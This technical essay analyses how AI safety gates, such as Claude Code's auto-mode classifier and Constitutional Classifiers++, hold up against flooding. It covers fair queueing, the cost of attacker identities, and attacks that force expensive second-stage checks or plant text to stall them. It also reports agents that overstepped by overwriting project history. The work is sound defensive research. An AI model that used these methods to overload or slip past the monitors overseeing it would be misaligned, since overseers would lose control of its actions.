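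More exact predictions of reply length would help, but researchers disagree about how exact they can be. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) predicts a range of likely lengths instead of one number, because a model picks each token partly at random and the same request can produce replies of different lengths. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) also considers length hard to predict, even with the same prompt and settings. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) relies on newer results to argue that predictions are now good enough to plan by. All three papers concern ordinary traffic. An attacker would look for text that the predictor wrongly expects to be quick to check, so good average accuracy offers little protection.

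Deducting the computation an item actually used from the sender's allowance avoids having to predict it, but one item can use far more than the remaining allowance before the deduction is made. The operator therefore also needs to limit the work per item, and to apply that limit at the right point. Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters a computationally intensive stage from caps on the results that leave it. A cap on results saves no computation if the gate writes a long analysis and then shows the user only the first line.

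### Fair queueing

Fair queueing gives each sender a separate queue and takes work from the queues in turn, so a sender who submits a thousand items mostly lengthens their own queue. Any share that one sender doesn't use goes to the others, whereas a fixed rate limit can turn work away while the gate is idle. Each turn has to allow the same amount of work rather than the same number of items, which is why network engineers usually count bits instead of packets.

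Language models complicate this, because the server doesn't know how long a reply will be and usually works on many at once. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed a method called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC):

1. The server keeps a counter of the service each client has received.
2. When it has room for another request, it takes the oldest one from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
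3. It adds the input tokens to that client's counter at once and the output tokens as the model produces them. In the experiments, an output token counted for twice as much as an input token.
4. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the server raises that client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the other waiting clients.

The last step stops a client from saving up unused service and then taking over the server. When Sheng and colleagues left it out, a client with repeated idle periods later received much more than an equal share.

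They proved that if two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive differs by at most

2 × max(wₚL, w_qM),

however long the period lasts. L is the longest permitted input, M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's working memory, and wₚ and w_q are the weights of input and output tokens. On their smaller test server M was 10,000, so the difference could never exceed 40,000 weighted tokens, or 20,000 tokens of output. No scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request can do better than half that bound.

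Sheng and colleagues also replayed traffic from a public chatbot site, divided among 27 clients. A limit of five requests a minute per client kept waits even but cut throughput to 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 under VTC. At 30 requests a minute, throughput recovered to 747, but long waits returned for everyone. In a separate test, one client increased its requests until they exceeded half the server's capacity, but the response time of a client with modest demand hardly changed.

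VTC doesn't interrupt a request that has started. On a gate that checks one item at a time, a check like the 12-minute one in Zhou and colleagues' tests would still hold up everyone else. The sender's next item would then wait longer, but the sender could avoid that extra wait by using a new identity.

Equal throughput also doesn't guarantee short waits. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) measured how long a client with modest demand waited for the first token of a reply while another client made heavy demands. Compared with the wait on their own system, FairInference, the wait was 66 times as long on a server without fair sharing and 28 times as long under VTC. FairInference estimates when each token would appear if the client had an equal share of the machine to itself, adds a permitted delay, δ, to set a deadline, and schedules the work to meet it. It can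 also reserve memory for each client. Otherwise, a busy client may push out another client's stored intermediate results, which the server then has to recompute or reload.

### One attacker with many identities

Suppose a gate can check 50 items a second. Ten honest users send 3 items each per second, 30 in total, and an attacker sends 1,000. If the gate drops items at random, each item has a 50/1,030 chance of being checked, so the gate checks about 5% of the honest users' items.

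With fair sharing among 11 senders, each is entitled to 50/11, or about 4.5 items a second. The honest users need only 3 each, so they get all they need, and the attacker gets the remaining 20.

If the attacker spreads the same 1,000 items over 100 identities, the gate gives each of the 110 senders about 0.45 items a second, so honest users get about 15% of their demand. With k hostile identities, honest users get 50/(3(10 + k)) of their demand, up to a maximum of 100%.

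| Attacker's identities | Honest demand served with fair sharing |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 100% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 24 | 49% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 333 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% |

With 333 hostile identities, each submits 3 items a second, the same as an honest user, and fair sharing does no better than dropping items at random. With more identities it does worse, because an identity that sends one item a second is entitled to the same share of the gate's capacity as a user who needs three.

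The formal guarantees weaken in the same way. Sheng and colleagues give a limit on how long a client with nothing waiting or running can wait for its next request to start. This limit is proportional to n − 1, where n is the number of clients. If their smaller server always processed at least 1,000 weighted tokens a second, the worst-case limit would be 400 seconds with 11 clients and about 73 minutes with 110. FairInference protects only clients who use less than an equal share, and 100 hostile identities make that share so small that an honest user may no longer qualify.

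A larger gate is harder to flood. A gate with 100 times the capacity and 100 times as many honest users would serve those users fully until the attacker had more than 666 identities. Whether fair sharing works therefore depends largely on the price of an identity.

### Raising the price of an identity

Network addresses are one of the easiest forms of identity to obtain. Sauter recommends capping requests per address, which stops a single careless program but not someone who rents or infects many machines. The cap can also limit everyone in an office that shares one address.

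Opening many accounts is harder if each one requires a payment or a verified organisation. But at 5 dollars each, 100 accounts cost 500 dollars, which may be a small sum to someone who wants to shut down a large service. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, so a customer can't gain capacity by adding users or keys. It gives new organisations low limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises the limits as each organisation builds a history.

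A fair scheduler can use the same idea by giving new accounts less weight. In the worked example, if each of the attacker's 100 new identities counts a tenth as much as an established user, honest users get 83% of their demand instead of 15%. But a new honest user would get only about 8% of their demand, and an attacker with stolen accounts could bypass the rule.

Proof of work requires senders to do computation instead of paying money. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that the sender of an email solve a moderately hard puzzle whose answer the recipient can check quickly. The effort is trivial for one message but large for a million. Laurie and Clayton (2004) objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that no single difficulty suits everyone. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and to hold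 back spammers who used other people's infected computers. Records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop many legitimate senders from sending their normal volume of mail.

The objection is even stronger for a gate that an attacker can stall with a few slow items. Suppose the sender must do ten seconds of computation for each item. An honest user whose agents send 3 items a second needs 30 processors working continuously. An attacker who sends 25 one-second items a minute, enough to saturate the earlier example gate, needs about four.

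Anonymous rate-limited credentials let people prove they are within a limit without revealing who they are. An issuer checks the person once, for example by confirming a paid account, and issues a credential good for N uses in some period. For each use, the person's software combines the credential's secret with a number from 1 to N to produce a tag, and proves that the number is in range without revealing it. Reusing a number produces the same tag, so the gate can detect overuse, but it can't tell whether tags made from different numbers came from the same credential.

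These credentials protect privacy, but the scarcity of identities still depends on how strictly the issuer checks people. They also make it harder to set limits based on the resources each person has actually used, since the gate can't tell which earlier items came from the same person. A related proposal, anonymous credit tokens, lets a holder spend varying amounts from a hidden balance, which would suit a gate whose checks differ in length.

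### Reserved capacity and separate queues

An operator can also reserve capacity that new identities can't use. If the example gate reserves 30 of its 50 checks a second for the ten established users, they keep full service no matter how many accounts the attacker opens. Newcomers, honest or not, share the other 20. Anthropic has sold something similar, a Priority Tier that let customers buy capacity in tokens per minute. It weighted those tokens by cost, so text the server had already processed and stored counted for a tenth as much when read again.

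Reserving capacity for trusted accounts works only while those accounts remain trustworthy. An attacker who steals one gets its reserved share, but not other customers' shares if each customer has a separate allowance.

Companies that serve many customers, or tenants, can go further and give each tenant a separate queue and machine. One tenant's flood then can't delay the others, but normal service is slower. By the earlier formula for exponential service times, an item spends an average of 50 milliseconds at a shared gate that can check 50 items a second and receives 30. If the company splits that gate into ten that can each check 5 items a second and receive 3, the average rises to 1/(5 − 3) seconds, or 500 milliseconds. Capacity per item is the same as before, but tenants can no longer use capacity that others leave idle.

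Separate queues in front of one shared machine avoid most of that loss but isolate tenants less well. The next tenant may have to wait for a long check to finish, and Bali and colleagues found that tenants can still displace one another's data from memory.

### When a legitimate agent carries the hostile text

All these methods rely on the sender being responsible for the work. That fails when an attacker plants text on a web page and a legitimate user's agent reads it. The gate identifies the sender as a paying customer with a good history and counts the slow check against that customer's usage.

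If only one user's agents find the text, fair sharing still partly protects other users. But the user whose agents found it runs out of credit despite doing nothing wrong, and the limit then blocks or delays that user's legitimate requests, much as account lockout does.

If many agents find the text, even the protection for others disappears. In the example with 20-millisecond checks, each of the ten users needs 3.6 seconds of the gate's time per minute, and an equal share is 6 seconds. If three of each user's 180 items per minute took one second each to check, all ten users would go slightly over their share. The gate would then fall behind, although nobody had sent an unusual number of requests, and fair sharing would have no heavy user to hold back.

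The operator could instead count the work against the source of the text, such as the web page or code repository it came from. This requires the agent to keep a reliable record of where each passage originated, which is difficult after one agent has summarised it for another. It is also hard to decide what counts as one source. A limit on a whole website would affect every honest project on a large code-hosting service, while an attacker could get around a limit on each page by creating more pages.

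### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

There is little public data on how quotas perform against attacks on AI gates, but arXiv recently tried one on a similar problem. Researchers post papers on arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that from 1 October each submitter could send only two papers a month. She called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. AI had removed the practical limit on how fast a person could write papers, and submissions had almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026.

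The rule was meant to share out the moderators' time. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small fraction of authors sent many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of that time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit per person doesn't limit the total, which can grow as long as more people submit. Even if everyone had used the full allowance, October's total would have required 21,076 submitters.

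The figure doesn't show that the cap failed. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives 26,646 submissions for September 2025, so the monthly total grew by an average of about 3.5% a month over the following year. October's rise is close to that trend, but submissions might have risen much more without the cap, and a single month can't show whether they would have. The total also doesn't show whether the most prolific submitters sent less or other people's papers moved faster, which would have addressed the problems Dietterich described.

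arXiv had already made new identities harder to obtain. Since January 2026, a first-time submitter has needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field, where previously an email address from a research institution was enough, as Jones (2026) reports. The cap itself has a gap, though. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards it, but a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. Five co-authors who take turns can therefore submit ten papers a month between them.

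## How can cheap checks protect expensive ones?

A lightweight first check can settle most legitimate items quickly, even while an attacker floods the compute-heavy check behind it. It also lowers the average compute per verdict, but an attacker can undo that saving by making items look suspicious enough to reach the second check. An operator therefore needs to cap the compute the second check uses, and most ways of doing so give up some accuracy.

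### The cost of a two-stage gate

Suppose a gate gives every item a first check that costs c₁ and sends a share f of items on to a second check that costs c₂. The mean cost per item is

c₁ + f·c₂.

If the second check uses 60 times the resources of the first (c₂ = 60c₁) and 8.5% of items reach it (f = 8.5%), the mean per item is 6.1c₁, about a tenth of what giving every item the second check would use. If an attacker makes every item look suspicious, f rises to 1 and the mean rises to 61c₁, ten times as much.

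Even then, the gate does only c₁ more work per item than a gate with no first check. But an operator who expects 6.1c₁ per item probably hasn't bought enough capacity for 61c₁. Suppose the first check takes 5 milliseconds (ms), the second takes 300 ms, and 20 items arrive each second. Utilisation is 0.61 when f is 8.5%. The gate saturates when f reaches 15%, so an attacker can stop it while 85% of items still look harmless to the first check.

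Forcing every item to the second stage multiplies the mean cost by (c₁ + c₂)/(c₁ + f·c₂). When c₁ is tiny, this is close to 1/f, so a gate that normally escalates one item in twenty can become almost twenty times as expensive to run. Hostile text that also lengthens the second check raises the cost further. If that check took 25 times as long, an increase within the range Zhou and colleagues measured, a hostile item would cost 1,501c₁, or about 246 times the ordinary mean.

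### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode's rules settle most file reads and edits without calling the classifier. If they settled 70% of all actions at almost no cost, the mean cost per action in the example would fall from 6.1c₁ to about 1.8c₁.

Rules save work safely only if they are narrow. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier, so Claude Code suspends such rules when auto mode starts.

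Anthropic described the classifier's two stages in March 2026. A filter answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", the model reads the same material again, writes out its reasoning and gives the final verdict. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the server can reuse nearly all its work on the input. The extra cost of the second stage is therefore mostly the reasoning it writes. (The ratio of 60 in the example is an illustration, not Anthropic's figure.)

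Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

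The second stage receives only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can release some of them but can't catch any that the filter missed. Adding it can therefore only reduce wrongful blocks and increase misses. Judging by the figures, the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed, 11% of the real dangerous ones and 4% of the synthetic ones. For every 10,000 harmless actions that the filter checks, this prevents about 810 wrongful blocks.

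The 52 real cases are too few for a precise estimate. A miss rate of 17% means nine missed cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The classifier ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its current error rates probably differ.

Longer reasoning may not prevent the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The filter, which writes no reasoning, missed fewer of these cases.

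### Attacks that force the second check

Researchers have attacked several staged systems, though these systems answered questions or classified text and images and did not serve as guards. An early target was the multi-exit neural network, which stops computing once an intermediate layer gives a sufficiently confident prediction. *A Panda?* (2020) describes DeepSloth, an attack that alters images slightly so that the network almost never stops early. The attack removed 90–100% of the efficiency gained from early exits. When a small device ran the first layers and a cloud server ran the rest, it increased delays by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a network on attacked examples, did not give adequate protection.

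Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, attacked pairs of models that answer questions about images. A small model answers first, and the question goes to a large one if the small model's confidence is too low. They trained a 16-pixel-wide patterned border that makes the small model spread its probability over more possible answers. On one set of exam questions, a small Gemma model's average probability for its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. Nearly all questions then went to the large model, even when the operator had set the threshold to send only a small share.

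This attacker needs the small model or a close relative of it, but doesn't need to know how the system measures confidence or where the threshold lies. A border trained on one set of questions also worked on two others. Compressing the images, adding noise or reducing the number of colours did not restore normal behaviour, but cropping the edges might stop this particular version. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker simply wants better answers at the provider's expense, so customers who mean no harm could overload a service's second stage in this way.

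In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked text systems in which a third, lightweight model judges whether the small model's answer is good enough. They added a short string to each query and tuned the string against the small model and the judge together. This raised token use by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%.

The two-stage formula explains why the increase wasn't larger. In one of their systems, a query cost 0.51 units on the small model, 25.19 on the large one and 10.37 on average. If the judge's own cost was negligible, about 39% of queries were already going to the large model. Sending every query there would raise the average cost to 25.7 units, an increase of 148%. The cost of a gate that normally escalates only 8.5% of items could rise by a much larger percentage.

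Sun and colleagues also tried filters for odd-looking strings. On news headlines, the attack raised the mean cost from 13.43 to 22.45 units, and the best of three filters brought it down to 17.37. Stricter settings caught more attacks but also more harmless text. The strictest version of one filter caught 78.5% of the hostile strings but wrongly acted on 45.5% of harmless inputs. The attacker in these tests could inspect the whole system. The main tests on unfamiliar systems used a version of the attack that keeps queries at the cheap stage, so they show a loss of accuracy, not a rise in cost.

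A badly placed threshold can have a similar effect without an attacker. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a guardrail that escalates items whose score lies within a margin of the threshold. For toxic language, the threshold and the margin were both 0.15, so the escalation range probably reached down to zero and included text that the classifier scored as plainly harmless. Most items went to the last stage, and the delay rose from about 59 ms to 75 ms.

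### What Constitutional Classifiers++ would cost at worst

Anthropic also uses staged checks to stop its chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three designs that judge each answer together with the question that prompted it:

- A single classifier reads every exchange.
- A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to one that costs three times as much.
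- A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing its answer.

The probe needs very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other studies in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of that model's accuracy with little more computation than the probe alone. However, only someone who runs the chatbot can read its internal numbers.

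In the next table, 100 represents the computation used by Anthropic's previous system. The last two columns apply the two-stage formula to Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

| Design | Usual computation | If every exchange were escalated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 150 | 150 | None |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | About 86 | 3.1 times |
| Probe first | 3.5 | About 64 | 18 times |

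The design with the probe has by far the largest possible increase, yet it uses the fewest units of the three in its worst case. An operator who looked only at amplification would choose the wrong design. The risk from flooding depends on whether the company keeps enough capacity for 64 units or only a little more than 3.5.

Staging did not noticeably weaken these gates. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts against the single classifier, 5 in 569,000 when the small classifier ran first, and 1 in 198,000 when the probe ran first. These counts are too small to rank the designs reliably. The design with the probe refused 0.05% of real traffic, and the one with the small classifier refused 0.036%. The testers were trying to extract dangerous answers, so the results don't show how easily someone could force escalation.

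### Gates with a ceiling on cost

The simplest way to limit how much a check writes is to have it give its verdict in one token, or none. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier output classifiers wrote no tokens, because an extra component turned the model's internal state directly into a score. Hostile text can't make such a check write a longer analysis. But these brief checks can be less accurate. Auto mode's filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 21 times as many as the full classifier.

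A gate that skips reasoning may lose less accuracy when its job is narrow. Uber's Persona Guardrail, which also answers with one token, only checks whether a message fits a particular agent's purpose. Pal and colleagues report that it was right 95.9% of the time on their benchmark and wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have stopped. A general-purpose guardrail was right 85.7% of the time and wrongly approved 25%. They did not compare Persona with a version that reasons, so it is unknown how much accuracy it loses by skipping that step.

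A one-token gate still has to read its input, so it also needs a size limit. An operator could split oversized items into pieces, but a gate that reads the pieces separately can miss a request spread across them. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers using a similar method, hiding parts of a forbidden question in different functions of a program and asking the chatbot to put them together. Reading questions and answers together made such attacks harder and halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but took 50% more computation than the previous system.

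If the gate needs to reason, the operator can set a hard limit on the length of its analysis. If an ordinary analysis takes 200 tokens and the limit is 1,000, planted text can make the analysis at most five times as long, even if the model falls into a loop. The operator can choose the limit by measuring how long the analyses of honest items are. A limit at the 99th percentile of those lengths leaves 1% of honest items without a verdict.

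A two-stage gate can fall back on its first check's result when the second check fails. If auto mode's second stage failed completely while its first-stage filter kept working, the filter's blocks would stand. The gate would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions, the filter's rate on its own, but the rest would still run, and fewer dangerous actions would get through than when both stages work.

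Some monitors have a built-in limit on computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe with several levels, each a more elaborate formula than the last, which stops as soon as its prediction is confident enough. With suitable settings, it was often as accurate as the full formula while using only slightly more computation than the simplest probe. Even if an attacker forced it through every level, the computation would have a fixed maximum because the number of levels never changes.

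### Reasoning without writing

A latent-reasoning guardrail reasons in the model's internal activations instead of writing out an analysis. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one, LR-GUARD, to imitate a guardrail that reasons in text. The text-based guardrail writes an argument that a prompt is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD replaces these three texts with 32 special tokens, 8 for each argument and 16 for the comparison. It processes all 32 in a single pass, so a hostile prompt can't add more.

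On one accelerator, handling one prompt at a time, LR-GUARD took 70 ms to give only a verdict, while its teacher model took 9,360 ms. When both also had to list the unsafe phrases they found, LR-GUARD took 505 ms and its teacher took 9,821 ms, so LR-GUARD was 19.4 times as fast. Giving only a verdict is safer against flooding, because a prompt stuffed with unsafe phrases could presumably make the list very long.

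LR-GUARD was nearly as accurate as the teacher. On a large test set, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections, with a maximum of 100) was 88.87, compared with 89.10 for the teacher. Another test mixed unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. LR-GUARD missed 4.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 3.0% for the teacher, and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for the teacher.

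The operator also loses the written explanation, although LR-GUARD can produce one afterwards. A human judge compared 100 of these explanations with the teacher's reasoning and found that 72 preserved all three parts of it. Producing an explanation brings the total time to about 2.8 seconds, so an operator who requested one for every block would again give attackers a slow stage to flood. All these tests used prompts, and an agent's actions could be harder to judge this way because they may depend on a long history.

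### Keeping untrusted text away from the gate

Anthropic withholds the contents of files and web pages from auto mode's classifier, mainly to prevent hostile text from manipulating it into a wrong verdict. This also shortens the input and keeps out most of the planted checklists that make guardrails write too much.

Removing the agent's own prose and the results of its actions from the classifier's input can even improve accuracy. The classifier did worse on cases of overstepping when Anthropic gave it this text. It missed the fewest cases when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

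The classifier loses track of where information came from. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. It also can't read a script the agent has downloaded, so it relies on a blunt default rule against downloading and running code.

Some hostile text can still get into a proposed action, for example if an agent copies part of a web page into a file. Anthropic also has a separate probe that scans everything the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. This probe does read untrusted text, but it doesn't make actions wait for a written analysis.

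### PD3F, a defence that learns from past use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, limit costs according to how each user has behaved. Their system is for servers that answer prompts, and it works in rounds:

1. After each reply, the server records the running time, peak memory, peak processor use, and the lengths of the prompt and reply. It compares these with the averages for harmless requests.
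2. It computes two scores from the comparison. One measures how much the request consumed, and the other how closely its pattern of use resembles a harmless request.
3. It adjusts the user's reputation. Two normal scores raise it, one abnormal score lowers it a little, and two abnormal scores lower it in proportion to the consumption.
4. In the next round, the server takes requests from the users with the highest reputations. Users who have waited a long time gradually regain theirs.
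5. Users with poor reputations get a lower limit on reply length. Past that limit, the server raises the probability of the token that ends the reply.

Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on six open models, usually with ten users sending five requests each. In most cases, PD3F completed more than four times as many harmless requests per second as a server that took requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as one that took users in turn. The time to process all requests fell by nearly half.

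PD3F usually made little difference when nobody was attacking, but Llama 70B took 7,916 seconds to finish a harmless workload with PD3F, compared with 4,750 seconds when requests were handled in order of arrival. Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as comparable without an attack, which isn't true of that model.

PD3F's main weakness is that it collects information about a request only after finishing it. A new user starts with a full reputation and gets the longest permitted reply, so an attacker who keeps changing accounts can get that length every time. On a gate, the penalties could also fall on honest users whose agents had read planted text. Ending an analysis early might leave the gate without a verdict, which isn't a problem with a chatbot's answer.

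### Choosing what to drop

An operator who has to shed load can use the first check to decide what to keep. In the gate with checks of 5 and 300 ms, 20 honest items arrive each second and 8.5% of them need the second check. If an attacker adds 5 items a second that all need it, the gate receives about 2.1 seconds of work every second. If it takes items in order of arrival, it can finish fewer than half of them, and the growing queue soon makes even those late.

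Now suppose the gate does all the first checks before any waiting second check. The first checks take only 0.125 seconds of each second, and they clear 18.3 of the 20 honest items. The remaining time is enough for about 2.9 of the 6.7 second checks requested in that second. If the gate chooses those at random and drops the rest, about 19 of the 20 honest items get a full verdict, even though the attacker has used up most of the second stage.

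The best order within the second stage depends on what happens to unchecked items. As before, q is the probability that an item is harmful, H is the harm and B is the loss from wrongly blocking it, and now c is the time its check takes. If the gate blocks unchecked items, a check helps only when the item is legitimate, and the gain per second is roughly (1 − q)B/c. The gate should therefore start with items that are probably legitimate, urgent and quick to check. If the gate lets unchecked items through, the gain per second is roughly qH/c, and the gate should start with the most dangerous items.

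Attackers will imitate whichever class of items the operator favours. If the gate checks dangerous-looking items first, they can send harmless junk that looks dangerous, and a harmful item queued behind the junk may get through unchecked. If the gate favours items that look quick to check, they can send items that look quick but take a long time. If it favours urgent requests, they can write "urgent" in theirs.

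Priority should therefore depend on facts that software can verify, such as which tool an action uses, which folder it changes and whether anyone can undo it. An attacker can fake these only by changing the action itself. Planted text might still get many agents to propose harmless actions of a high-priority kind, so the operator should also cap each kind's share of the second stage. Checking some actions at random makes it harder for an attacker to predict which ones will go unchecked.

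### What a test of a gate should report

A gate's average resource use and accuracy on ordinary traffic are poor predictors of how it will behave in a flood. A useful test would include these five measurements, taken while an attacker who knows the gate's design tries to make each one worse.

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Worst cost per verdict | The most computing time that any single item can use, with every stage and retry included |
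| Late verdicts under attack | The share of legitimate items whose verdict arrives after a stated deadline |
| Unchecked share | The share of items without a completed check, with those blocked and those let through counted separately |
| Honest goodput | The number of legitimate items allowed in time each second, compared with the number before the attack |
| Recovery time | The time from the last hostile item until waits return to normal |

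None of these measurements is enough on its own. A gate that instantly blocks everything has no late verdicts, so the problem shows up only in its goodput. But goodput can also be excellent because a gate lets everything through unchecked. Zhang and colleagues count harmless requests completed per second, which is close to honest goodput but includes requests that finish too late to be useful.

Testers should also report the ordinary load, the number of hostile items and the error rates at the same settings. A gate can look robust only because the tester left it nearly idle, or because its operator tightened a reasoning limit until the gate missed dangerous actions.

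Recovery can take longer than the attack. If the gate in the last example dropped no requests, ten minutes of flooding would leave about 11 minutes of unfinished work. Ordinary traffic uses 61% of the gate's capacity, so the gate would need another 29 minutes to catch up, and longer if callers sent their requests again. The simulated callers in a test should therefore give up and retry as real ones do.
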